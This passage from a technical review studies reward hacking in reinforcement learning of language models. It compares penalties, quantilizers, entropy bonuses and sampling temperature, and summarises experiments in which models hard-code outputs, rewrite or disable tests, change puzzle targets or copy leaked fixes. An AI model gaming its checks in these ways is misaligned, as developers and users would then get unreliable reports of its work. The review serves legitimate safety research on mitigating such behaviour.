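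However, a developer has to know the correlation to set the penalty. In this example, if the penalty has less than half the suggested weight, the best policy picks the exploit every time. A developer who estimated the correlation from sampled answers could miss the exploit, just as when estimating the guaranteed floor. The correlation would then look perfect, and the formula would suggest no penalty.

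### Results in five environments

Besides traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues tested a pandemic simulator in which the proxy ignores the political damage from lockdowns, and a diabetes simulator in which the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. They also trained a chat model using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the fifth environment, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

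The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
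| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty produced policies far worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalties on actions prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators they improved little or not at all on the reference. The penalty on visits improved on the reference in all four environments where the two penalties differ. It closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward for glucose, but only 11% for the pandemic. These figures use the best coefficient for each method, which a developer could find only by measuring the true reward.

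In the glucose simulator, a policy can exploit the reward while a penalty on its actions stays small. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step has nearly the same action probabilities, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy visits detects this directly, because the reference policy rarely reaches such glucose levels.

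### Why the same objection applies to action entropy

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their theorem covers any f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, under any scaling. For every such penalty, there is a decision problem in which some policy beats the reference on the penalized objective but gets less true reward.

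Maximizing action entropy is equivalent to minimizing KL divergence from uniformly random actions, so an entropy bonus is a form of KL regularization. The theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because the decision problem in the proof uses a reference policy that isn't uniform. But an entropy bonus has the same underlying problem, because it depends on the action probabilities and not on where the actions lead.

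Suppose an agent chooses at every step between slightly too little and slightly too much insulin. One policy picks the low dose 60% of the time, and another picks the high dose 60% of the time. After 100 steps, the first has given on average 20 more low doses than high ones, and the second has given 20 more high doses than low ones. Only one of these policies may be exploiting the reward, but both receive the same entropy bonus because both have 0.67 nats of entropy at every step. A state-entropy bonus would depend on which glucose levels the agent visits, but it would still reward spreading visits evenly over healthy and dangerous levels.

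Laidlaw and colleagues prove that divergence in actions equals divergence in visits for a chat model that writes one response and then stops, since each response is a single action. For KL divergence, the equality also holds when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools, such as coding agents.

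### Difficulties with penalizing visits

In a large environment, a developer can't compute the divergence between the trained and reference policies' visits exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network that learns to tell the two sets of visits apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained this way still visited situations the reference never did, where the guarantee doesn't hold. The network had received too few updates to detect these situations, and training it more thoroughly greatly reduced such visits.

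They also replaced the fixed proxy with an adversary that can choose any reward with the given correlation to the proxy. The resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. Unlike the adversary behind an entropy bonus, this one is constrained only on behavior that the reference policy shows, so it can assign very bad rewards to any other behavior.

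A second difficulty arises when good behavior is far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe reference, a policy that hacked the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. They checked whether any weight on the visit penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. There may be no such weight, because a light penalty favors the hacking policy and a heavy one favors the reference.

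When the policies chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, a suitable penalty weight existed in all ten runs of the Absent Supervisor environment and in none of the other three environments' runs. With mostly deterministic policies, one existed in 0% to 60% of runs. This test only ranked three finished policies, and training with a penalty might have found a good compromise between them. It still shows that a safe reference doesn't ensure that some penalty weight will work.

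### Quantilizers

A quantilizer avoids extreme optimization by choosing at random among fairly good actions. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes the proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designers start from a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. The agent ranks these actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top share q, which is the best tenth when q = 0.1.

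This limits the harm an agent can do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of an action and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Keeping only the top share q multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q, so

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more proxy reward.

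If the trusted distribution is the good reference from the thousand-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the exploit 1% of the time and an honest answer the rest of the time. The chance of picking the exploit rises to 10% with q = 0.01 and 100% with q = 0.001.

A KL penalty sets no such fixed limit, because the factor exp(r/β) depends on the size of the proxy reward. If the exploit's proxy reward rises from 2 to 4, its share at β = 0.5 grows from 1.3% to 42%. The quantilizer's choices stay the same, because it uses only the ranking. Picking the best of n sampled answers has a similar limit, since it makes any answer at most n times as likely.

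How a method softens its choices therefore matters, as well as which reference it uses. Even with uniform choice as the trusted distribution, a quantilizer that draws from the top 11 of the thousand answers is honest 91% of the time, while the Boltzmann policy never exceeds 13.7%. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related bound for an agent that chooses at random among N situations with an observed reward of at least d. If k of them are really worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least d (1 − k/N). For real text, however, sensible answers are such a tiny share of all strings that q would have to be minute, and the limit of 1/q would be too large to be useful. A quantilizer for language therefore needs to start from a trusted model, just as a KL penalty does.

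*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose q, the top-scoring fraction of that distribution the quantilizer samples from. Lowering q appears to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. If a trusted model already copies leaked fixes in 10% of its attempts, and these attempts score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 copies a leaked fix every time.

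Heavy-tailed errors also remain a problem. Kwa and colleagues studied selecting all answers above a proxy threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. When errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward returns to that of the trusted distribution as the threshold rises. The limit on harm still holds, but the agent gains nothing from optimizing.

MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Ranking whole ten-step attempts would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the agent would need a way to sample complete attempts from the trusted distribution and compare them before acting.

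## Does a more random policy find more exploits?

The penalties and quantilizers in the previous section limit how much probability a policy can give to an exploit. But training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has found it, so an entropy bonus might increase reward hacking by helping the policy find exploits that a less random policy would never sample.

A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy during training. If each rollout contains an exploit with probability p, the chance that N rollouts contain it at least once is

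1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per rollout has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 rollouts. If extra entropy made the exploit ten times as likely per rollout, that chance would rise to 63%, and the run would probably find it.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack with a reward model based on a language model's judgments of progress in the game. Their agent succeeded at one task 40% of the time, far more often than they expected, by using a loophole that bypassed the dungeon. Earlier algorithms had missed this loophole, and Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent found it because it explored more deeply. But the extra exploration came from the reward model's guidance, so the case doesn't show that more random actions would also have found the loophole.

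### Short exploits and long ones

An exploit usually needs some tokens that the model rarely writes and others that it writes almost every time. A higher-entropy policy writes the rare tokens more often but is also more likely to miss the others.

Suppose an exploit starts with a token that has a probability of 1%, each later token has a probability of 99%, and extra entropy changes these probabilities to 9% and 91%. An exploit with five later tokens then becomes about six times as likely, rising from 0.95% to 5.6%. An exploit with 50 later tokens becomes less likely, falling from 0.6% to 0.08%, because the model is now more likely to depart from the exploit at each of those tokens. With about 26 later tokens, the probability of the exploit stays about the same.

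A coding agent can hard-code an expected output in a few tokens, but copying a fix from a project's history takes several correct commands. Entropy may therefore help an agent find the first exploit but hinder it from finding the second. Çağatan and Zhao gave a similar reason why an entropy bonus didn't help their agents complete laps.

The same reasoning applies to honest solutions. Entropy makes a short, unusual idea easier to find and a long, exact program harder to finish, so it could help either the exploit or the honest solution more.

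### Finding an exploit once is rarely enough

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model must succeed with a rare action to learn it. In the paper's puzzle game, an agent has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is usually the better choice.

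They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, controlling how often those games showed a player switching tools in time, and then trained the models further with GRPO. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine pairs of obstacle and tool, 138 for none, and the other 19 for only some.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was its expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the model can learn to switch only from these groups. If each attempt switches and wins with probability q, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and the expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all the groups in a run. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% when the expected number was about 10, 50% when it was 35, and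 90% when it was 80.

The table applies their fitted curve to an exploit, assuming 10,000 rollouts in groups of eight.

| Probability of the exploit per rollout | Chance that it appears | Expected successful groups | Chance that the model learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | 97 | 96% |

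The argument that a more random policy finds more exploits is strongest for exploits the model already tries occasionally. Making an exploit ten times as likely raises the model's chance of learning it from 10% to 96% if its initial probability is 1 in 1,000, but hardly matters if its initial probability is 1 in 100,000.

These figures are only a rough guide. The threshold of 35 is specific to the puzzle and the training recipe, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. The rare action was also a correct one rather than an exploit. GRPO should reinforce a rewarded exploit in the same way, because it responds only to the reward, but the threshold could be different.

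Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied group size but kept the sampling temperature at 1 and used no entropy bonus. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 learned the switch, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256 did. Runs with larger groups sampled the switch about as often, but the model learns little more from several successes in one group than from a single success.

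More training can make up for an exploit's rarity. When the original games showed the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no run learned it with the ordinary budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times the budget. So a policy with little entropy may miss an exploit in a short run and still learn it in a longer one. In the runs that failed, though, training reduced the model's small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. An entropy bonus might keep such a rare action available for longer.

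### Rare exploits that take over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments with planted exploits. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps.

| Planted word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
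|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, and that rare exploits only take longer. The experiment supports this only for exploits that the model samples during the run. At 128 stories per step, a run produces 12,800 stories, so "Tuesday" would appear in about 20 of them even without training. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have an 88% chance of never appearing. The starting rates are also uncertain, because all of them are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in only one of 640 stories and "Copper" in two.

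Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found a weaker link between starting rate and the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. They ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, the model could write its own test function and get full reward by passing it. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt.

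A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with the same settings also differed. In the hard-coding environment, rollouts that passed only the visible examples were more often flawed attempts at a real solution than clear hard-coding, yet hard-coding still came to dominate training. Starting frequency therefore matters, but it doesn't determine which behavior dominates.

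Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 could make hacking start earlier, even though larger groups made learning less likely in the puzzle results. The number of problems per step stayed at 16, so the total number of rollouts quadrupled. For an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000, this raises the expected number of successful groups per step from 0.25 to 0.99. The count of successful groups is consistent with both results.

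Deng and colleagues kept the sampling temperature at 0.7 and list no entropy bonus among their settings. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each position. An exploit that needs one of those tokens can't appear until training has made the token more likely for some other reason. This cutoff could keep the policy from sampling an exploit even if an entropy bonus made the exploit slightly more likely.

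### Honest work competes with the exploit

In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the model for following several formatting rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The difficulty of the honest task changed how quickly "silver" spread:

| Reward for following the rules | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| Average over seven rules | 77 |
| Average over all the rules | 58 |
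| Full reward for following any one rule | 51 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 47 |
| Reward only for following every rule | 38 |

The exploit spread slowly when the model could steadily improve at the honest task, faster when it already had the maximum score on that task, and fastest when it could not reach the maximum. Forbidding the letter "v" made the exploit spread faster because the rule was hard to follow in any response, even though it should have discouraged the word "silver".

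More entropy could therefore slow hacking if it helps the model find better honest answers. It could also speed up hacking if random mistakes make the honest task too hard, especially when the model loses the whole reward for a single mistake. Prime Intellect varied the planted word, the scoring and the prompts, but reports no runs with different entropy bonuses, temperatures or group sizes.

Deng and colleagues also found signs of competition. Hacking began relatively early when training started with easy problems and moved on to hard ones. They suggest that correct rollouts were too rare on the later problems to compete with the exploit. They then used their training simulator to choose four other orderings, and hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. The share of correct solutions that didn't use the exploit was also slightly higher before hacking began,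 so the delay didn't come from the model learning less.

An exploit can also spread because it tends to occur in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge that scored answers against written criteria. They added a bonus for one of four features: specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a healthcare dataset.

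Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how quickly a model finds an exploit. The model learned the exploit in six of the eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It usually did so earlier when the rewarded feature was about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, or more common. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and the model took 460 and 478 steps to exploit it. This pattern is only suggestive because it rests on six cases, and other differences between the features could also explain it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model did not hack the other two settings because the rewarded behavior was too rare to find in time.

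A related property, exploitability, is how quickly an exploit spreads once the model has found it. The fixed format spread much more slowly than the other features. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Extra entropy would probably make such a strict format even harder to produce.

When Wang and colleagues raised the judge's bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, one word-based exploit began at step 70 instead of step 133, but the fixed format spread at about the same speed. They don't report comparing different entropy bonuses, temperatures or group sizes.

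### Models that can hack but rarely try

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack was unexpectedly difficult. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were buggy attempts at a real solution that a weak checker had accepted.

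A prompt that made the models look for exploits also made them learn exploits, which fits the idea that discovery can be the bottleneck. But the models may also have tended not to use exploits that they could find. To study this, EleutherAI fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5%.

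Model size alone doesn't explain such differences. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while a 7-billion-parameter version first needed fine-tuning on examples.

It makes little difference to discovery whether an exploit is rare because the model doesn't know it or because the model tends not to use it, since training gets few chances to reinforce it either way. But an entropy bonus may be a poor way to overcome a tendency not to use known exploits, because it makes individual tokens more random, whereas the request to look for exploits changed what the model was trying to do.

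### Settling on the first exploit

Entropy might also help after a policy finds an exploit, by keeping it from settling on that exploit before it finds a legitimate solution. Models can settle quickly even without training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and access to a hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

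*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes how strong an exploration term must be to stop a policy from settling on one answer. The policy is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, so the reward is misspecified whenever the majority is wrong.

In their simplest model, the exploration term pulls the policy toward uniformly random choice among n answers. If one answer already has probability M and the others share the rest equally, preventing collapse takes a coefficient above

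(n / (n − 1)) · M(1 − M)

as long as M is below one half. With ten answers, the required coefficient is about 0.1 when the answers are nearly equally likely, and 0.28 when one answer is close to half. An exploration term that is strong enough early in training may therefore be too weak once an exploit has become common. According to Hwang and Hwang, a higher sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy collapses in this setting, not whether it does.

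Exploration that treats all answers alike provably preserves their ranking, much as entropy does in a Boltzmann policy, so it can't put a correct answer ahead of a wrong majority answer. In a test on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made the model more likely to answer correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but it made a single attempt less likely to be correct. With an exploitable reward, such a bonus might preserve some honest behavior while the exploit remains the most likely behavior.

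### Experiments that varied the randomness

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing the discovery argument in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They turned real regulations into simulated environments, leaving out amendments that later closed loopholes. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose strategies that score well under the remaining rules. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it, so the model couldn't keep using the first exploit it found.

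The experiments varied the sampling temperature and the entropy coefficient separately in three environments, which covered insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. The table shows the average share of known loopholes that the model found.

| Setting | Loopholes found |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 67% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 70% |
| Temperature 1.0, no entropy bonus (baseline) | 70% |
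| Temperature 1.5 | 80% |
| Entropy coefficient 0.001 | 63% |
| Entropy coefficient 0.01 | 73% |
| Entropy coefficient 0.1 | 67% |

The model tended to find more loopholes at higher temperatures, consistent with the discovery argument, while the entropy bonus had no clear effect. But the differences are small. The results for each environment are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten known loopholes in each and 30 in total. If so, the model would have found 24 at the highest temperature, 21 at the baseline and 17 at the lowest temperature, compared with 19, 22 and 20 at the three entropy settings. The temperature trend also doesn't hold in every environment. For insider trading, the model found 60% of the loopholes at a temperature of 0.5 but only 30% at 0.7.

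Across all 32 environments based on real regulations, strategies sampled from the original model, before reinforcement learning, found 54% of the loopholes, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning with the same number of rollouts. Most of the loopholes were therefore common enough to find without it, which left less room for an entropy bonus to help.

The entropy coefficients may also have changed the policy's randomness very little. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared two runs with the same coefficient. Entropy fell when the model trained on mathematics alone and rose out of control when it trained on mathematics and code. A test of the discovery argument therefore has to measure the resulting entropy as well as set the coefficient.

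Liu and colleagues tested how many different loopholes a model finds, and their results weakly support the prediction that a higher temperature uncovers more of them. They didn't test whether entropy makes a model start exploiting a single, lasting flaw sooner. If the count of successful groups also applies to exploits, an entropy bonus should have the largest effect on short exploits that already appear in roughly one rollout in a thousand. It should have little effect on much rarer ones, and it could delay exploits that need many exact tokens. These predictions follow from the experiments on rarity and group size, but none of those experiments varied an entropy bonus.

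## Does sampling temperature change how often a model exploits its reward?

Developers can change the sampling temperature τ while collecting rollouts for training, as in the loophole experiments above, or later, when the trained model answers users. Changing it later requires no further training, so if a higher temperature made a trained model exploit less, raising it would be the easiest protection available.

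### Heating a single choice

The sampler turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Suppose a coding agent's next token determines whether it searches the git history for the fix (logit 2), debugs (logit 1) or produces nonsense (logit 0).

| τ | Search history | Debug | Nonsense | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
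| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

At temperature τ = 0, the model by convention always takes the most likely token. Temperature doesn't affect how the options rank, so the exploit is the most likely option at every temperature. Raising τ from 1 to 2 lowers the exploit's probability by about 16 percentage points and raises the probability of debugging by 6 points and of nonsense by 10.

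For a single choice, sampling temperature and the entropy coefficient are interchangeable. A Boltzmann policy has probabilities proportional to exp(r/α), and sampling from it at temperature τ makes them proportional to exp(r/(ατ)). In the thousand-answer example, a policy trained at α = 0.1 and sampled at τ = 3 would therefore behave like one trained at α = 0.3. This equivalence does not hold for language models because they sample one token at a time.

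### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

Suppose a model's first token commits it to an exploit 40% of the time and to honest work 60% of the time. There is only one way to finish the exploit, but there are ten equally likely ways to finish the honest work, so the exploit has a probability of 40% and each honest answer has 6%. The table shows how often the model exploits when the sampler applies temperature to each token, and when it applies temperature to the probabilities of complete answers.

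| τ | Exploit rate, tokens tempered | Exploit rate, whole answers tempered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 82% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 21% |

Lowering the temperature moves the exploit rate in opposite directions under the two methods. With an ordinary sampler, it favors honest work, because the exploit has a 40% probability at the first token and honest work has 60%. Tempering whole answers favors the exploit, because its 40% is then weighed against 6% for an honest answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to normalization, since an ordinary sampler rescales the probabilities at every token and whole-answer tempering rescales them once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two distributions differ, and a later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), shows that they can be almost disjoint even for strings of two tokens.

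The Boltzmann formulas in earlier sections describe whole answers, so they don't predict the effect of ordinary sampling temperature. Neither does the result from Liu and colleagues, whose speech model hacked its reward more when trained at a lower reward temperature, because that temperature sharpened the target for whole sequences.

### Why a sampler can't undo training

Sampling at a higher temperature would not reproduce the effect of training with a stronger KL penalty, even if the sampler tempered whole answers. In the thousand-answer example with the good reference model, training with a weak penalty of β = 0.1 puts 98% of the probability on the exploit. Training at β = 0.3 instead would have made 91.6% of answers honest. Sampling the β = 0.1 policy at τ = 3 also reduces the influence of the proxy reward by a factor of three, but it weakens the reference model's bias toward sensible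 answers too. If the answers within each class are equally likely, the result is 40% honest, 30% exploit and 30% useless.

Raising the temperature of token sampling ruins the text long before it makes a strongly learned exploit rare. Suppose that at a routine position the right token has a probability of 99.9% and 100,000 wrong tokens share the rest equally. The right token's probability falls to 98% at τ = 1.2, 68% at τ = 1.5 and 9% at τ = 2. Real models spread the remainder less evenly, which softens the effect, but an answer has hundreds of such positions, and each is a chance for an error. A model that has learned to choose an exploit over honest work 99.99% of the time would still choose it 99% of the time at τ = 2.

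Sensitivity to temperature can also change during training. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained math models on rollouts at τ = 1, tested them at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and found that test temperature mattered more as training went on. An exploit rate measured at one temperature may therefore be a poor guide to the rate at another, especially late in training.

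### Hacking at two temperatures

*Countdown-Code* compares exploit rates at two temperatures. The model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for its expression, and a second file with the test. It returns both files and earns the proxy reward if the test passes. The true reward checks the expression against the original puzzle. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to always pass.

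The experimenters trained eight models on these puzzles with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. The fine-tuned models almost never hacked at first, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

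The temperature comparison covers two of the hacking models after training:

| Model | Training | Hacking at τ = 0 | Hacking at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO only | 60.7% | 60.0% |

A higher temperature reduced hacking by 11 percentage points in the larger model and hardly at all in the other. The comparison doesn't include the true reward at each temperature, so we can't tell whether honest success rose when hacking fell. If the hacking rates count all attempts, the larger model solved at most 3.7% of puzzles honestly at τ = 0 and at most 15% at τ = 1.

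Random token errors could account for the whole drop in the hacking rate. To cheat, the larger model has to write a modified test file in a valid format, and one wrong token can make the attempt fail. If the file takes 200 tokens and each has a 1 in 1,600 chance of such an error, the hacking rate falls from 96.3% to 85%, with no increase in honest work.

The kind of exploit didn't change with temperature either. At τ = 1, the larger model still disabled the test in 99.96% of its hacks, and the smaller model still changed the target in all of its hacks.

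The experimenters suggest that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the larger model's probability on one stereotyped response. But a model with nearly all its probability on one response should behave almost the same at τ = 0 and τ = 1, and the larger model's behavior changed. The smaller model's behavior may have stayed stable for a simpler reason. In a published example, it tried three expressions, failed to reach 57, and changed the target to 175, the value of its last expression. If it usually cheats after failing, its hacking rate depends on how often it fails, which temperature may not affect much.

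Other changes had much larger effects on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Removing o4-mini's cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero and brought the true reward to about 0.78. Penalizing detected hacks during reinforcement learning cut hacking below 20% while the true reward kept improving. A strict instruction not to touch the test also suppressed hacking, but the true reward fell to zero, which the hacking rate alone would not have shown.

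### How rollout temperature changes the policy

During training, temperature affects what the model learns as well as what it samples. The simplest case is REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, relative to ordinary sampling, REINFORCE raises policy entropy when rollouts are sampled at a temperature τ above 1 and lowers it when τ is below 1.

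For example, suppose a coding agent copies a leaked fix 90% of the time and repairs the bug 10% of the time, and the tests accept both. The average update to each behavior's logit is then proportional to its frequency in the rollouts minus its current probability. At τ = 1 these are equal, so the average update is zero. At τ = 2 repairs make up 25% of rollouts, so training makes them more common. At τ = 0.5 they make up only 1.2%, so training makes them even rarer.

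Sampling at a higher temperature therefore favors whichever accepted behavior is less common. This reduces exploitation if the exploit already dominates, but early in training the exploit is usually the rarer behavior, so a higher temperature makes it more common. A higher temperature also makes the model more likely to discover an exploit in the first place, as the previous section explained.

Li and colleagues tested whether the entropy gain comes from the unusual samples or from how the update weights them. They added several versions of a REINFORCE term to GRPO. In one, they sampled at the ordinary temperature but weighted tokens as if they came from a tempered policy, and entropy stayed stable. In another, they sampled from the tempered policy but reweighted the tokens to match the ordinary policy, and entropy collapsed. A developer could therefore sample rollouts at a high temperature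 and correct for it in the update. This would remove most of the push toward rare behaviors, but the model would still be more likely to find exploits.

GRPO also learns from rejected answers, for which temperature has the opposite effect on entropy. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that accepted answers sampled at high temperature raised entropy in a 7-billion-parameter math model, while rejected ones made it fall faster, because penalizing a rare token makes it rarer. When they changed the temperature of all rollouts in ordinary GRPO, entropy fell at every setting. Their method adds a few accepted answers, sampled at a higher temperature when entropy is below a target and a lower one when it is above. It raised the average score on seven math benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.8%, while ordinary entropy bonuses gave between 47.2% and 51.7%. The rewards came from correct answers,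 so these gains don't show whether the method reduces exploitation.

### Rewards for confidence

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* gives a more direct test, because its proxy rewards were badly flawed. The experimenters trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code and rewarded it for confidence instead of correctness, using four measures of confidence. With each measure, the model learned to write short, overconfident answers. In runs at the default τ = 1, average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer within 100 steps.

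The experimenters also trained with rollouts at τ = 0.8 and τ = 1.2. All of these runs collapsed too. The table shows each run's peak and final accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that serves as the true reward.

| Rewarded measure | τ = 0.8, peak | τ = 0.8, end | τ = 1.2, peak | τ = 1.2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform choice | 15.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
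| Low token entropy | 15.9% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Probability of the written answer | 15.2% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Lead of the top token over the next | 15.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% | 11.8% |

The higher-temperature runs ended between 0.8 and 1.8 points lower with every reward. The gaps are uncertain because not all runs lasted equally long, but there is no sign that a higher temperature protected the model. GRPO with real tests reached 15.4% and didn't collapse. The experimenters still recommend a high temperature when using confidence rewards early in training. This has some support, since the higher-temperature run peaked higher with two of the four rewards, but a developer would have to stop training near the peak, which requires measuring the true reward.

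Confidence is an unusual proxy because it directly rewards low entropy. A higher temperature makes the rollouts more random without changing the reward, so the update still reinforces the most confident answers among them. Temperature might have a different effect on how often a model exploits a loophole in a coding test.

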